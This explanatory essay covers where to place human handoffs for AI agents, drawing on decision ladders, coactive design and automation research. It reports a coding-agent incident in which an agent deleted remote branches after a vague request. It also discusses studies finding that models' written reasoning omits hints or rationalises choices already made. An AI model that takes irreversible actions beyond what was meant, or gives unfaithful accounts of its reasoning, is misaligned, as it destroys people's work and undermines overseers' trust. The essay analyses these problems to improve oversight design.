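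The unanticipated case for basket trading begins when the market doesn't fill orders. The trader has to find out why and decide whether the problem can be fixed. If too few people are trading a stock, for instance, the trader may give up on restoring the proportions for now.

When trend-following fails, the cause may be a bug, a political event or a market in which trading has dried up, as happened in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. The trader, who performs none of the steps in routine operation, now has to observe what is happening across several stocks and indexes, diagnose the kind and size of the disturbance, and evaluate what to aim for. The algorithm has already observed, analysed and decided, but on assumptions that may no longer hold. The trader also has to find out whether the exchange has processed the algorithm's orders.

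Li and Burns expect such problems to be harder than average, because the algorithm handles the small fluctuations itself. The trader also has fewer ways to respond. They can adjust the algorithm's settings or order it to sell before the losses grow, but a system that trades in milliseconds may be hard to interrupt.

In the table, the trader takes on the same four steps in both unanticipated cases. A basket trader already interprets results and defines tasks every day, so only observing and identifying are new. A trend-following trader normally does none of these steps and has to start all four at once, in the middle of a crisis. When placing a handoff, a designer should therefore compare the steps it gives the person with the steps that person normally performs.

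The ladder can also suggest conditions for a handoff. Li and Burns list reasons for moving each step between the trader and the software. The trader might take back interpretation because the algorithm has misread the market. The trader might also take it back when the algorithm has read the market correctly but the consequences are unacceptable, a case that a confidence threshold would miss. For example, the strategy could amount to spoofing, the illegal use of fake orders to mislead other traders.

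Li and Burns built their model from published descriptions, observation at a Canadian trading-software company and discussions with its staff traders, because secrecy in the industry kept them from watching professional traders directly. The model gives good reasons to expect traders to struggle at particular steps, but Li and Burns didn't measure whether they do or estimate how much.

### Approving the end of a chain

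An agent with an approval checkpoint resembles the trend-following system more than basket trading. The approval prompt appears at "execute", which is late even within the last stage, because the agent has already defined the task and chosen the procedure. The person must decide whether to approve an action without having seen the steps that led to it.

Suppose the manager sees a request to resubmit the hotel claim for $200. The traveller's name is right, the receipt matches and the amount is within the cap. The request doesn't show that the agent considered an exception and decided against it, or that the traveller will pay the other $40. To find this out, the manager would have to go back to the rejection and work through the ladder's steps from there, and few people will do that for a request that looks correct. A mistaken prompt usually looks like any other, so the manager has less warning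 than the trader in a crash, who at least knows that something is wrong.

Rasmussen and Goodstein described the same problem in nuclear plants. A designer automates a safety shutdown and tells the operators to step in if it doesn't work properly. The operators' nominal job is only to watch, but they can't judge when to override the shutdown unless they know the whole background to the decision, including the designer's reasons. Rasmussen and Goodstein complained that operators usually received plenty of facts about how the equipment worked but very little about why the designers had chosen it.

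The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) lists what a reviewer needs at a handoff: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, the remaining uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. On the ladder, the evidence corresponds to the observations and the proposed action to the procedure, while the uncertainty could concern any step. The list omits the goal that the agent chose, which is what the manager most needs to know for the hotel claim.

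More information won't always be enough. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that a person's final decision on a military target can become meaningless if language-model agents have already combined and interpreted the intelligence data. The agents process too much for anyone to follow in real time, so the overseer would need another AI tool, which would do some interpreting of its own. The paper leaves open whether such second-hand oversight is sufficient. The problem is smaller for a hotel bill because the manager can open the receipt.

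Moving the handoff up the ladder to "evaluate", before the agent drafts anything, addresses part of the problem. The manager then decides directly whether to put the traveller or the budget first, which is a choice that needs the manager. But a person who decides this early hasn't checked the later steps. A design like Guarded Commits can cover that gap, mostly without the manager, because the software only has to compare the final claim with the one the manager approved.

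### Does an agent follow these steps at all?

The ladder came from studies of people, and a language model may work differently. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even when it reads like the steps of the ladder, with observations followed by a diagnosis and a comparison of options.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and others in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a lower rate of omission, with hints missing from the reasoning in roughly 40% of test cases. A model may also keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, according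 to research by Boppana and others cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On the decision ladder, such an agent would choose first and write its evaluation of the options afterwards.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) adds that in such cases the model has difficulty hiding its computation from a monitor that reads the text. This is some reassurance for hard tasks, but less for an easy one like the hotel bill, where the model could probably pick an answer without writing anything down.

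The best reply to the objection is that the ladder describes the work, not the worker's mind. Naikar states that it represents what has to be done, regardless of how or by whom, and that Rasmussen meant it to be useful for design, not a true account of human thinking. Rasmussen and Goodstein explicitly allowed the decision maker to be a human or a computer.

Naikar compared the ladder with a model by Gary Klein and his colleagues, who concluded from more than 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and other experts that they seldom compare options. The experts recognise a situation as typical, think of a typical response and may imagine how it would play out. Naikar could plot each version of this strategy as a route on the ladder. But the ladder left out how the experts reached their decisions, such as by matching features or building a story, because cognitive work analysis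 deals with strategies in a separate phase. The ladder can leave out a language model's methods for the same reason.

People's own reports were incomplete too. Rasmussen thought that much of skilled performance ran in a fast, parallel system that operators couldn't describe, and that their comments gave only occasional signs of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* offers a similar explanation for language models, whose computation is spread across many parallel processes while they produce text one word at a time.

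The hotel claim still depends on the amount, the cap, the reason for the overspend and a choice between two goals, whatever happens inside the agent. The designer can ask whether the agent obtained the facts and who made the choice. The harness can check the first of these from its record of tool calls, which shows, for example, whether the agent opened the receipt.

This reply justifies using the ladder to map the work, but not trusting the agent's account of its own reasoning. If a designer adds boxes for "diagnosis" and "goal chosen" to the approval prompt, the agent will fill them in fluently, but its answers may be rationalisations. It is safer to attach the receipt and the policy themselves, and to let the manager choose the goal instead of judging the agent's reasons for its choice.

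A harness can hold a tool call, but it can't pause an agent partway through its reasoning. The agent may identify, interpret and evaluate in a single pass of its loop, with no event between these steps. A designer who wants a handoff at "evaluate" therefore has to tie it to something the harness can detect, such as a rejected claim over the cap with no exception on file, and make the agent stop there before it drafts a new one.

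## How would the two models be turned into handoff rules for an agent?

A designer can turn the two models into a handoff rule in five steps: model the work domain, match its functions to the situations in which they occur, trace the decision on a decision ladder, assign each part of the decision to the agent or a person, and write the rule. A real incident with a coding agent is small enough to work through all five steps. The models and numbers here are illustrative because Anthropic's report of the incident doesn't describe the repository.

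### The request to clean up old branches

A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, separate from the main version. It consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes. When the work is finished, a programmer merges the branch, which adds its commits to the main version. Branches can be local, on one programmer's computer, or remote, on a server the team shares. Programmers often forget to delete a branch after merging it, so merged branches accumulate on the server.

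In the incident Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would now block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

Blocking the deletions prevents the damage, but the list of branches still needs tidying. Auto mode's classifier also can't separate the safe deletions from the risky ones, because it isn't given what the agent learned about each branch.

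Suppose the agent takes "old" branches to be those with no commits in the last 90 days, and finds 40 of them on the server. The user owns 34, of which 25 are merged and 9 are not. Colleagues own the other 6 and have merged 4 of them.

### Step 1: model the repository

A small abstraction hierarchy is enough for this task:

| Level | The repository |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Letting a team build and release one product together |
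| Values and priority measures | Tidiness, no lost work, respect for others' ownership |
| Purpose-related functions | Developing changes separately, combining them, keeping a history, removing what nobody needs |
| Object-related functions | Storing commits, recording authors and dates, comparing branches, deleting a branch's name |
| Physical objects | Commits, branches, the server's copy, the programmers' own copies |

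The links upward from "removing what nobody needs" lead to all three values. Removing branches makes the list tidier, but it can also lose work or take something from a colleague.

The downward links show how work gets lost. Deleting a branch removes its name but not its commits. If the branch is merged, its commits are still part of the main version, and anyone who noted the last one can recreate the branch in seconds. If it is unmerged, the server may eventually discard the commits, and the work then survives only if someone has another copy. Whether the same command does harm can therefore depend on the branch.

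The analyst then turns the values into limits where possible. "No lost work" becomes a rule that every commit must remain part of the main version or another branch. "Respect for others' ownership" becomes a rule that only a branch's owner can agree to delete it. Tidiness has no natural limit, so it remains an aim.

When a task has criteria but no limits, far more is left to decide. In *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to the Design of Rapidly Reconfigurable Interfaces*, Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues analyse a simple command exercise in which some units find targets and others attend to them. A unit can attend to the most dangerous target first or take the shortest route, and these two criteria often put the targets in different orders. In the repository, deleting the user's 25 merged branches breaks neither limit, but deleting the 9 unmerged ones could lose work, and deleting any of the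 other 6 branches needs a colleague's consent.

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) use the second level of the hierarchy in much the same way for a team of software agents exploring a simulated maze. They define an agent's "integrity" as not violating the values at that level, whatever its own goals are. This is a useful precedent, although those agents followed simple rules and had no language model.

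### Step 2: set functions against situations

Analysts use a contextual activity template to show when the work happens, which the hierarchy doesn't cover. The template is a grid with situations across the top and functions down the side. The analyst marks the cells where a function can occur and those where it usually does. *Analysing activity in complex systems with cognitive work analysis* (Naikar, Moylan and Pearce, 2006) gives guidelines for the template.

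In the exercise that Jenkins and colleagues analyse, a unit can record a target's type and location only while searching in the field. Anyone can calculate the target's danger level in any situation, although this usually happens in the field too. An organisation can therefore move the calculation to its command centre, but not the recording.

For the repository, the important differences are whether the user is available and whether the team is about to release its product:

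| Function | Normal week, user present | Normal week, user away | Release freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare branches | Usual | Possible | Possible |
| Delete the user's merged branches | Usual | Possible | No |
| Decide what to do with the user's unmerged work | Usual | No | Possible |
| Ask colleagues about their branches | Usual | Possible | Possible |

During a freeze, no one may change the server's branches, so even a harmless deletion has to wait. If the agent runs overnight, it can compare branches and delete merged ones, but it has to hold its question about unmerged work until morning. A rule that specified only the kind of action would treat these situations alike.

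The template also limits the analysis left for the designer. Comparing branches is safe in every column, so it needs no handoff, but the designer still has to draw a decision ladder for the decision about unmerged work.

### Step 3: find the judgments on the ladder

For a normal week with the user present, the ladder looks like this:

| Step | What has to be settled | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
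| Activation | Whether anything needs doing | The user's request |
| Observe | Which branches exist, who owns them, when they last changed and whether they are merged | The server's records |
| Identify | Which branches are "old", and whether the request covers remote ones | What the user meant |
| Interpret | What each deletion would lose, and for whom | Mostly the server's records |
| Evaluate | Whether a shorter list is worth that loss | The owner's priorities |
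| Define task | Whether to delete, keep or archive each branch | The owner's choice |
| Formulate procedure | Which commands to use | The software's documentation |
| Execute | Nothing further | |

Someone has to use judgment at "identify", to decide what "old" means, and at "evaluate", to weigh the loss of an unmerged or foreign branch against a tidier list. The agent can look up or work out nearly everything else.

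In the incident, the agent seems to have gone almost straight from a list of names to a command. A pattern can only match names, and a name doesn't show whether the work is finished or who still wants it. For example, a branch called "old-login" may hold a colleague's half-finished replacement for the login page.

The two judgments matter more for some branches than for others. If the user meant "older than a year" and the agent used 90 days, the agent may delete some merged branches that the user would have kept, but recreating each one takes seconds. The same mistake with an unmerged branch could destroy weeks of work. The agent can therefore use a provisional meaning of "old" for the 25 merged branches, but it has to show the user that meaning when it asks about the rest.

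The agent could instead begin by asking what "old" means. That would be only one question, but the user would have to answer it without seeing which branches their answer affects. Someone who says "90 days" might change their answer after seeing that the list includes an experiment they meant to return to in the spring.

The designer also has to tie these judgments to something the harness can detect. For example, the team can block the agent from deleting remote branches through shell commands and give it a tool that accepts a list of branch names. The harness then looks up each branch's owner and status on the server before deleting any of them. This check doesn't depend on how the agent describes the branches or whether it considered ownership.

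### Step 4: allocate the work

In social organisation and cooperation analysis, the phase that deals with who does what, the analyst shades each part of the earlier diagrams to show who could perform it. In the exercise that Jenkins and colleagues analyse, only one type of unit can detect targets and only the other can attend to them, so only one type can do the work at each foot of the decision ladder. In the clean-up, by contrast, the agent can do the work at both feet, gathering data and running commands, but it needs people near the top.

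Shading shows which allocations are possible, but the designer still has to choose one. Analysts have also neglected this phase. Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues (2008) found that military studies concentrated on the earlier phases, and applied this one to helicopter mission planning in *Using cognitive work analysis to explore activity allocation within military domains*.

Shading also doesn't show how one partner could help another. Coactive design, a method for designing teams of people and robots, does. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing a job into tasks and assigning them overlooks how partners rely on each other during the work. This reliance can be necessary, as when a robot can't lift a heavy box alone, or optional, as when one partner warns another that the floor is wet. Robot designers still use the method. *A System for Fast, Resilient,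 and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), for example, bases its operator interfaces on it.

Its main tool is the interdependence analysis table. For each task, the designer rates how well one partner could do it and how much the other could help, using four colours:

| Colour | For the partner doing the task | For the partner helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
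| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The designer then swaps the roles and rates the tasks again, which can reveal a better arrangement. A table for the clean-up, with the agent doing each task, might look like this:

| Task | Agent | Person helping | Who may decide | Allocation |
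|---|---|---|---|---|
| List branches, owners and dates | Green | Red | Nobody needs to | Agent |
| Say what "old" means | Yellow | Yellow | The user | Agent proposes, user can change it |
| Work out what a deletion would lose | Yellow | Yellow | Nobody needs to | Agent, with the evidence on show |
| Choose what happens to the user's unmerged work | Orange | Orange | The user | User |
| Choose what happens to a colleague's merged branch | Yellow | Yellow | The colleague | Colleague |
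| Delete branches and keep a record | Green | Red | Whoever made the choice | Agent |

The column for who may decide is an addition to coactive design. The colours rate capacity, which Johnson and colleagues define as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a task requires. Johnson and colleagues recognise that partners can also depend on each other for permission, but the colours don't record this. On capacity alone, the colleague's help with a merged branch would be optional, because the agent can see that the branch's commits are safe. The agent still needs the colleague's consent because the colleague owns the branch.

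Swapping the roles improves the allocation of unmerged work. If the user makes the choice, the agent can list what each branch contains, so the user can decide far faster than if they had to compile the list by hand.

Baber and colleagues score the colours from 3 for green to 0 for red and add up the scores for each member of the maze team. A high total suggests that a member can take on many tasks. The totals would mislead a designer deciding where to place handoffs, because someone whose help would only speed up a task scores 3, while someone whose help is essential scores 1. The designer needs to look for essential help in the individual rows.

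Coactive design also sets three requirements for supporting whichever arrangement the designer chooses. Observability means each partner can see what matters about the other's work, predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do, and directability means each can change what the other does. In the clean-up, the user should be able to see what is on each branch, know in advance which branches the agent will delete without asking, and decide separately what happens to each of the others.

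Johnson and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Fong that resembles a handoff in an agent's task. When a robot couldn't tell whether it could drive past an obstacle, it sent a person a picture with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. That default would be wrong for deleting unmerged branches, because a user who doesn't answer hasn't agreed to lose anything, and keeping a branch does almost no harm.

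Another example shows what can happen when automation removes a person's chance to check the work. Johnson and colleagues' team entered a contest in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The team recorded the movements for picking up a hose and had the robot replay them. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't reliably position its hand or check its own grip, and the operator couldn't check it during the replay either. When the team played the steps one at a time, the operator could see a mistake coming but couldn't correct it without starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps.

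During five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 of these recorded sequences and let half of them run without intervening. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. It won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, although a contest between teams can't isolate the effect of a design method. A single command to delete 40 branches resembles the first version of the recording, because the user can only approve or reject the whole command.

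### Step 5: write the rule

The rule has to specify the trigger, the question, the person and the information:

| Part | For the clean-up |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent asks to delete a remote branch that is unmerged or belongs to someone else, or the harness can't establish its status or owner |
| Question | For the user's own branches: delete, keep or archive? For a colleague's: keep it, or ask the colleague? |
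| Person | The user, except that only the owner can agree to delete a colleague's branch |
| Information | The 90-day meaning of "old" and, for each branch, its owner, its last change, a summary of any unmerged work and what deletion would lose |

Outside a release freeze, the agent deletes the user's own merged branches without asking, and records the name and last commit of each so that someone can recreate it. It asks about all the other branches in one question, and keeps them if nobody answers.

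The agent has to do more than ask a question about the 6 colleagues' branches. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which examines how organisations make work difficult for AI, observes that work requires routing, authorisation and escalation when authority is spread among several people. The agent therefore has to find each owner, get that person's consent and know whom to ask if the owner has left the company. The rule could name the team leader as the person to ask if an owner has left.

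The team would also have to reconcile this rule with auto mode. By default, the classifier doesn't treat "clean up my branches" as permission to delete a batch of them. Anthropic lets teams add exceptions to the classifier's instructions, so the team could add one for the owner's merged branches and test that the classifier applies it correctly. The user's request would be just as vague, but permission to delete these branches would come from a policy the team had agreed on beforehand.

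### Comparing the interruptions

Claude Code users can still choose to approve every command by using the manual mode that *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists among the settings. The number of prompts then depends on how the agent writes its commands. Deleting the 40 branches one at a time causes 40 prompts, plus any for commands that list the branches, while deleting them all with a single pattern-matching command causes one prompt for the deletion.

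An irreversibility rule can be crude or careful. A crude one labels every remote deletion irreversible. A careful one checks whether the branch is merged first:

| Rule | Prompts for the deletions | What the user sees | Deleted without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every command | 1 to 40 | A command containing branch names or a pattern | None |
| Irreversibility, crude | 1 to 40 | The command and a warning | None |
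| Irreversibility, careful | 1 to 11 | The command and a warning about unmerged work | 25 of the user's branches and 4 of the colleagues' |
| Derived rule | 1 | 15 branches, with the facts and choices for each | 25 of the user's branches |

The incident's own command and the derived rule each need only one interruption, but the command leaves the user more work. A user who sees a pattern has to work out which branches it matches, which of those are unmerged and whose they are. That means starting at the bottom of the decision ladder, with nothing to suggest that the effort is worthwhile. Under the derived rule, the user starts at "evaluate" with the facts already gathered.

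The careful irreversibility rule comes close to the derived one. Under it, the agent stops for the same 9 unmerged branches belonging to the user and for 2 belonging to colleagues. But it deletes the colleagues' 4 merged branches without asking, because irreversibility doesn't cover ownership. A designer could add ownership to the rule, but would first have to notice that it matters.

Answering one question about 15 branches still takes effort, and a hurried user could select "delete" for all of them. The interface can make this less likely by setting every branch to "keep" by default and having the user pick the ones to delete. No experiment has compared this rule with the alternatives, so the case for it rests on the reasoning behind it and on evidence that people review single commands badly.

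### Is a question worth its cost?

Whether an approval checkpoint is worth having depends partly on how often the reviewer catches mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the catch rate and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but asking costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

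*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With a perfect reviewer, *d* is 1, and this becomes the threshold from *Act or Escalate?*.

Suppose one deletion in 200 is wrong, so *p* is 0.005. A wrong deletion costs $2,000 of lost work, and a prompt costs $2 of the user's time. Without a prompt, the expected loss is $10 per deletion, so the catch rate must exceed 20% for the prompt to pay for itself. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, each prompt prevents $1.36 of expected losses and costs $2. Forty such prompts would cost the team $25.60 more than they saved.

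The derived rule changes the result mainly by choosing better moments to ask. Suppose there is a 10% chance that deleting all 15 remaining branches would include one $2,000 mistake, and the longer question costs $5 to answer. Asking is then worthwhile if the catch rate exceeds 2.5%, so the agent should ask even a rather careless user.

Under the test, the agent should not ask about the 25 merged branches. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants one back and recreating it costs $5, the expected loss is $1. Even a perfect reviewer can't save more than that, so a $2 question would be a waste. More generally, when *p* × *L* is less than *c*, no improvement to the prompt or the reviewer can make the question worth asking.

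Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025) use a related test in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, which describes a system of four language-model agents that write software tools. Their formula calls for a person when the expected benefit outweighs the cost and the agent's chance of success is below a threshold for acceptable risk. It also caps the person's total time, so each question leaves less time for others. In the system they built, however, they set the trigger by hand or with simple heuristics. A team with a coding agent would probably have to do the same, because the team rarely knows *p* or *d* and can only guess at *L*.

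The formula treats each prompt separately, but each one can make the next less effective. If the catch rate is 5%, as it was for Anthropic's testers late in a session, the $2 prompt prevents only $0.50 of losses. The full cost of a prompt therefore includes the losses from mistakes the user later misses because of it.

It also leaves out correct actions that the reviewer refuses and any delay while the agent waits. An agent that stops at 11 p.m. with a two-minute question may lose a whole night of working time. An average can also hide rare disasters. A team might accept losing $2,000 once in 200 deletions but not a one-in-a-million chance of losing the whole repository, even though the second risk could have a smaller expected loss.

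The costs and losses may also fall on different people. If the agent deletes a colleague's branch without asking, the user saves $2 of time and the colleague loses the work. Adding the two together gives a sensible answer for the company as a whole, but it doesn't entitle the user to accept the colleague's risk. So the agent should ask the colleague even if the catch rate is low.

Finally, the formula assumes that an action is already right or wrong and that the reviewer's job is to notice which. It doesn't suit an unfinished experiment that the user may or may not continue, because there is no error to catch until the user decides. Waterson and colleagues would call the user's choice a decision point, and the summary of what would be lost in a deletion puts the responsibility point beside it.

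### Where a simpler rule does as well

If the user were the only programmer on the project, all 40 branches would be theirs, and the careful irreversibility rule would stop for the same branches as the derived rule. The derived question would still be easier to answer, but the team could get most of that benefit by adding a summary of the unmerged work to the prompt, which it could think of without a five-level model.

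A simple rule is also enough for an action that would cause a large and obvious loss, such as deleting a customer database. The person who runs the database should approve the deletion, and a decision ladder would only confirm this. In other cases, the team can do without a handoff. If the server can prevent everyone except a branch's owner from deleting it, that restriction protects colleagues more reliably than having the agent ask first.

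The full analysis is more useful when the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the command doesn't show, and when several people have a claim on the result. It also makes more sense for a task the agent performs every week than for one it performs once. A team that spends two days analysing a clean-up it does once a year will probably never recover the time.

### What the analysis misses

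Suppose someone set up a live website years ago to load its code from one of the 25 merged branches, and nobody has changed that branch since. Under the derived rule, the agent deletes the branch without asking because the user owns it, it is merged and it is old. The site then fails the next time it restarts. Under the rule of asking before every command, or a crude irreversibility rule, the agent would at least have shown someone the branch's name before deleting it.

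The harness couldn't have detected a problem, because every fact it checked was correct. The error is in the abstraction hierarchy, which has no value such as "keeping services running" and no link from branches to the systems that use them. These omissions also make the cost test unreliable. If there is a 1% chance that the 25 branches include one whose deletion would cost $5,000, the expected loss rises by $50. A $2 question is then worth asking if the user would notice the problem more than about 4% of the time.

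An analyst is more likely to find such links by studying how people actually use the repository than by reading its documentation. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* makes this kind of study the first of three steps in its method for dividing work between people and AI, and recommends observing and interviewing experienced staff. Its worked example, a company that prepares quotations for heating systems, is fictitious, like the clean-up. For the repository, the analyst would interview the engineer who maintains the website, who may never create a branch and so wouldn't appear in a list of the repository's users.

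Anthropic says one honest mistake agents make is believing that a branch is their own when it isn't. A harness can make the same mistake if it treats the branch's creator as its owner, because a colleague may have since taken over the work. Checking who made the most recent commits would catch some of these cases, but it would miss a colleague who relies on the branch without adding to it.

Some errors only cause unnecessary questions. Many teams combine all of a branch's commits into one new commit when they merge it. The main version then contains the changes but not the original commits, so a simple check reports the branch as unmerged. For such a team, the agent would list most of the finished branches in its question, and the user would soon learn to delete everything on the list. The designer would have to compare the contents of the branches instead of their commits, or use the server's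 record of which proposed changes the team had accepted.

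## Which parts of a decision can be automated without weakening the person who takes over?

Under the clean-up rule, the agent gathers the facts and the user chooses what to delete. If the agent fails halfway through, the user may have to finish the job, and how well they can do it may depend on which parts of the work they have been doing. Researchers studied this effect long before language models, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students at simulators. They still disagree about which parts of the work matter and whether the results apply to trained professionals.

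### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who distrust the operator automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both tasks harder because the operator no longer does the routine work that kept them informed and in practice.

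Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and it develops only through use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned through manual control, and that later generations would never get that experience.

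The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which includes their own predictions and decisions as well as the readings. At manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who takes over after an agent has worked for three hours similarly needs more than a list of changed files. They need to know which approaches the agent tried, why it dropped them and what it was about to do next.

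Companies often install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that closer checking would require the computer to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if they are less efficient.

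### Experiments on being out of the loop

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industrial experience. In the 1990s, Mica Endsley and others ran experiments that varied how much of a task a computer did. They measured situation awareness, which is noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Being removed from direct control by automation, or "out of the loop", can reduce this awareness.

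In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness better than full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a route may read it without thinking about the roads, as they would have to if they worked it out themselves.

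Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided the work more finely. They used a ten-level scheme that appeared in full in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). It assigns four functions to the person, the computer or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. At the five levels below, the person and the computer share the monitoring:

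| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students played a game in which boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes before these reached the centre, but they could not eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked the student about its state.

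While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where the computer helped carry out actions but not choose them. When it failed, students recovered better if they had been helping carry out the actions, and worse if they had been queuing up boxes in advance, as they did under batch processing and automated decision making. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students who queued up boxes were concentrating on future targets and ignoring the current state of the game.

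In these results, making choices didn't reliably keep people aware of what was happening. Students understood the game better at levels of automation that didn't require them to select a strategy, apparently because they had more time to look at the screen. In batch processing, they made every choice and still recovered slowly. A user who approves a plan and lets an agent carry it out for an hour is in a similar position, because they chose the steps but don't know which ones have worked.

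### The lumberjack effect

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence by some of the same researchers, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the pattern with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall". More automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails.

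For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by each outcome, counting only statistically significant differences. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is, if there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three versions of a system make three pairs. If the more automated version performs better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. The averages for the four main outcomes were:

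| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers then looked at six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. A hospital system that diagnoses an infection is the first kind, and one that also recommends an antibiotic is the second. In these experiments, the average tau rose to +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 for performance after it failed.

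The researchers attribute this to people staying more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, which helps them when they have to work by hand. If that is right, an agent should hand over after gathering and analysing the facts but before making the choice, which on the decision ladder means before "evaluate". The boundary also matters because the choice depends on values. A diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong, but choosing a treatment means weighing an unnecessary operation against an untreated disease, and the system may weigh them differently from the doctor or the patient.

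However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors. One is in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which compared three aids for supervising a simulated process. The meta-analysts also identified the boundary after seeing the overall results, while checking several possible explanations. And tau measures only the direction of an effect, so a loss of two seconds and a loss of two minutes can both produce −1.

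The individual experiments also disagree. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, one of the 18, situation awareness rose with automation (tau of about +0.60), while performance after a failure hardly changed. The overall averages gave little support to the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation. Each increase seemed to bring some risk, so no level was clearly safe.

Irons and colleagues conclude from their literature review that automating the decision brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three stages. By that advice, an agent could gather facts, analyse them and carry out whatever the person chose. This is reasonable for everyday performance, but Kaber and Endsley's students recovered better when they had helped to carry out the actions. People who only make the choice may therefore choose well without being prepared to take over.

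### A test with nuclear operators

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, so the lumberjack effect might occur only in students learning unfamiliar games. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The crews followed operating procedures on a computerised system that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In each scenario, they tested the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. They were supposed to notice this and close a second valve to block the leak. The fault mattered again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down automatically.

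As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness improved, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in their scores. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about relying on the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the lumberjack effect properly. Their main objection was that a valve had failed, not the procedure system. The effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, and an aid that keeps working might well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also noted that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect one.

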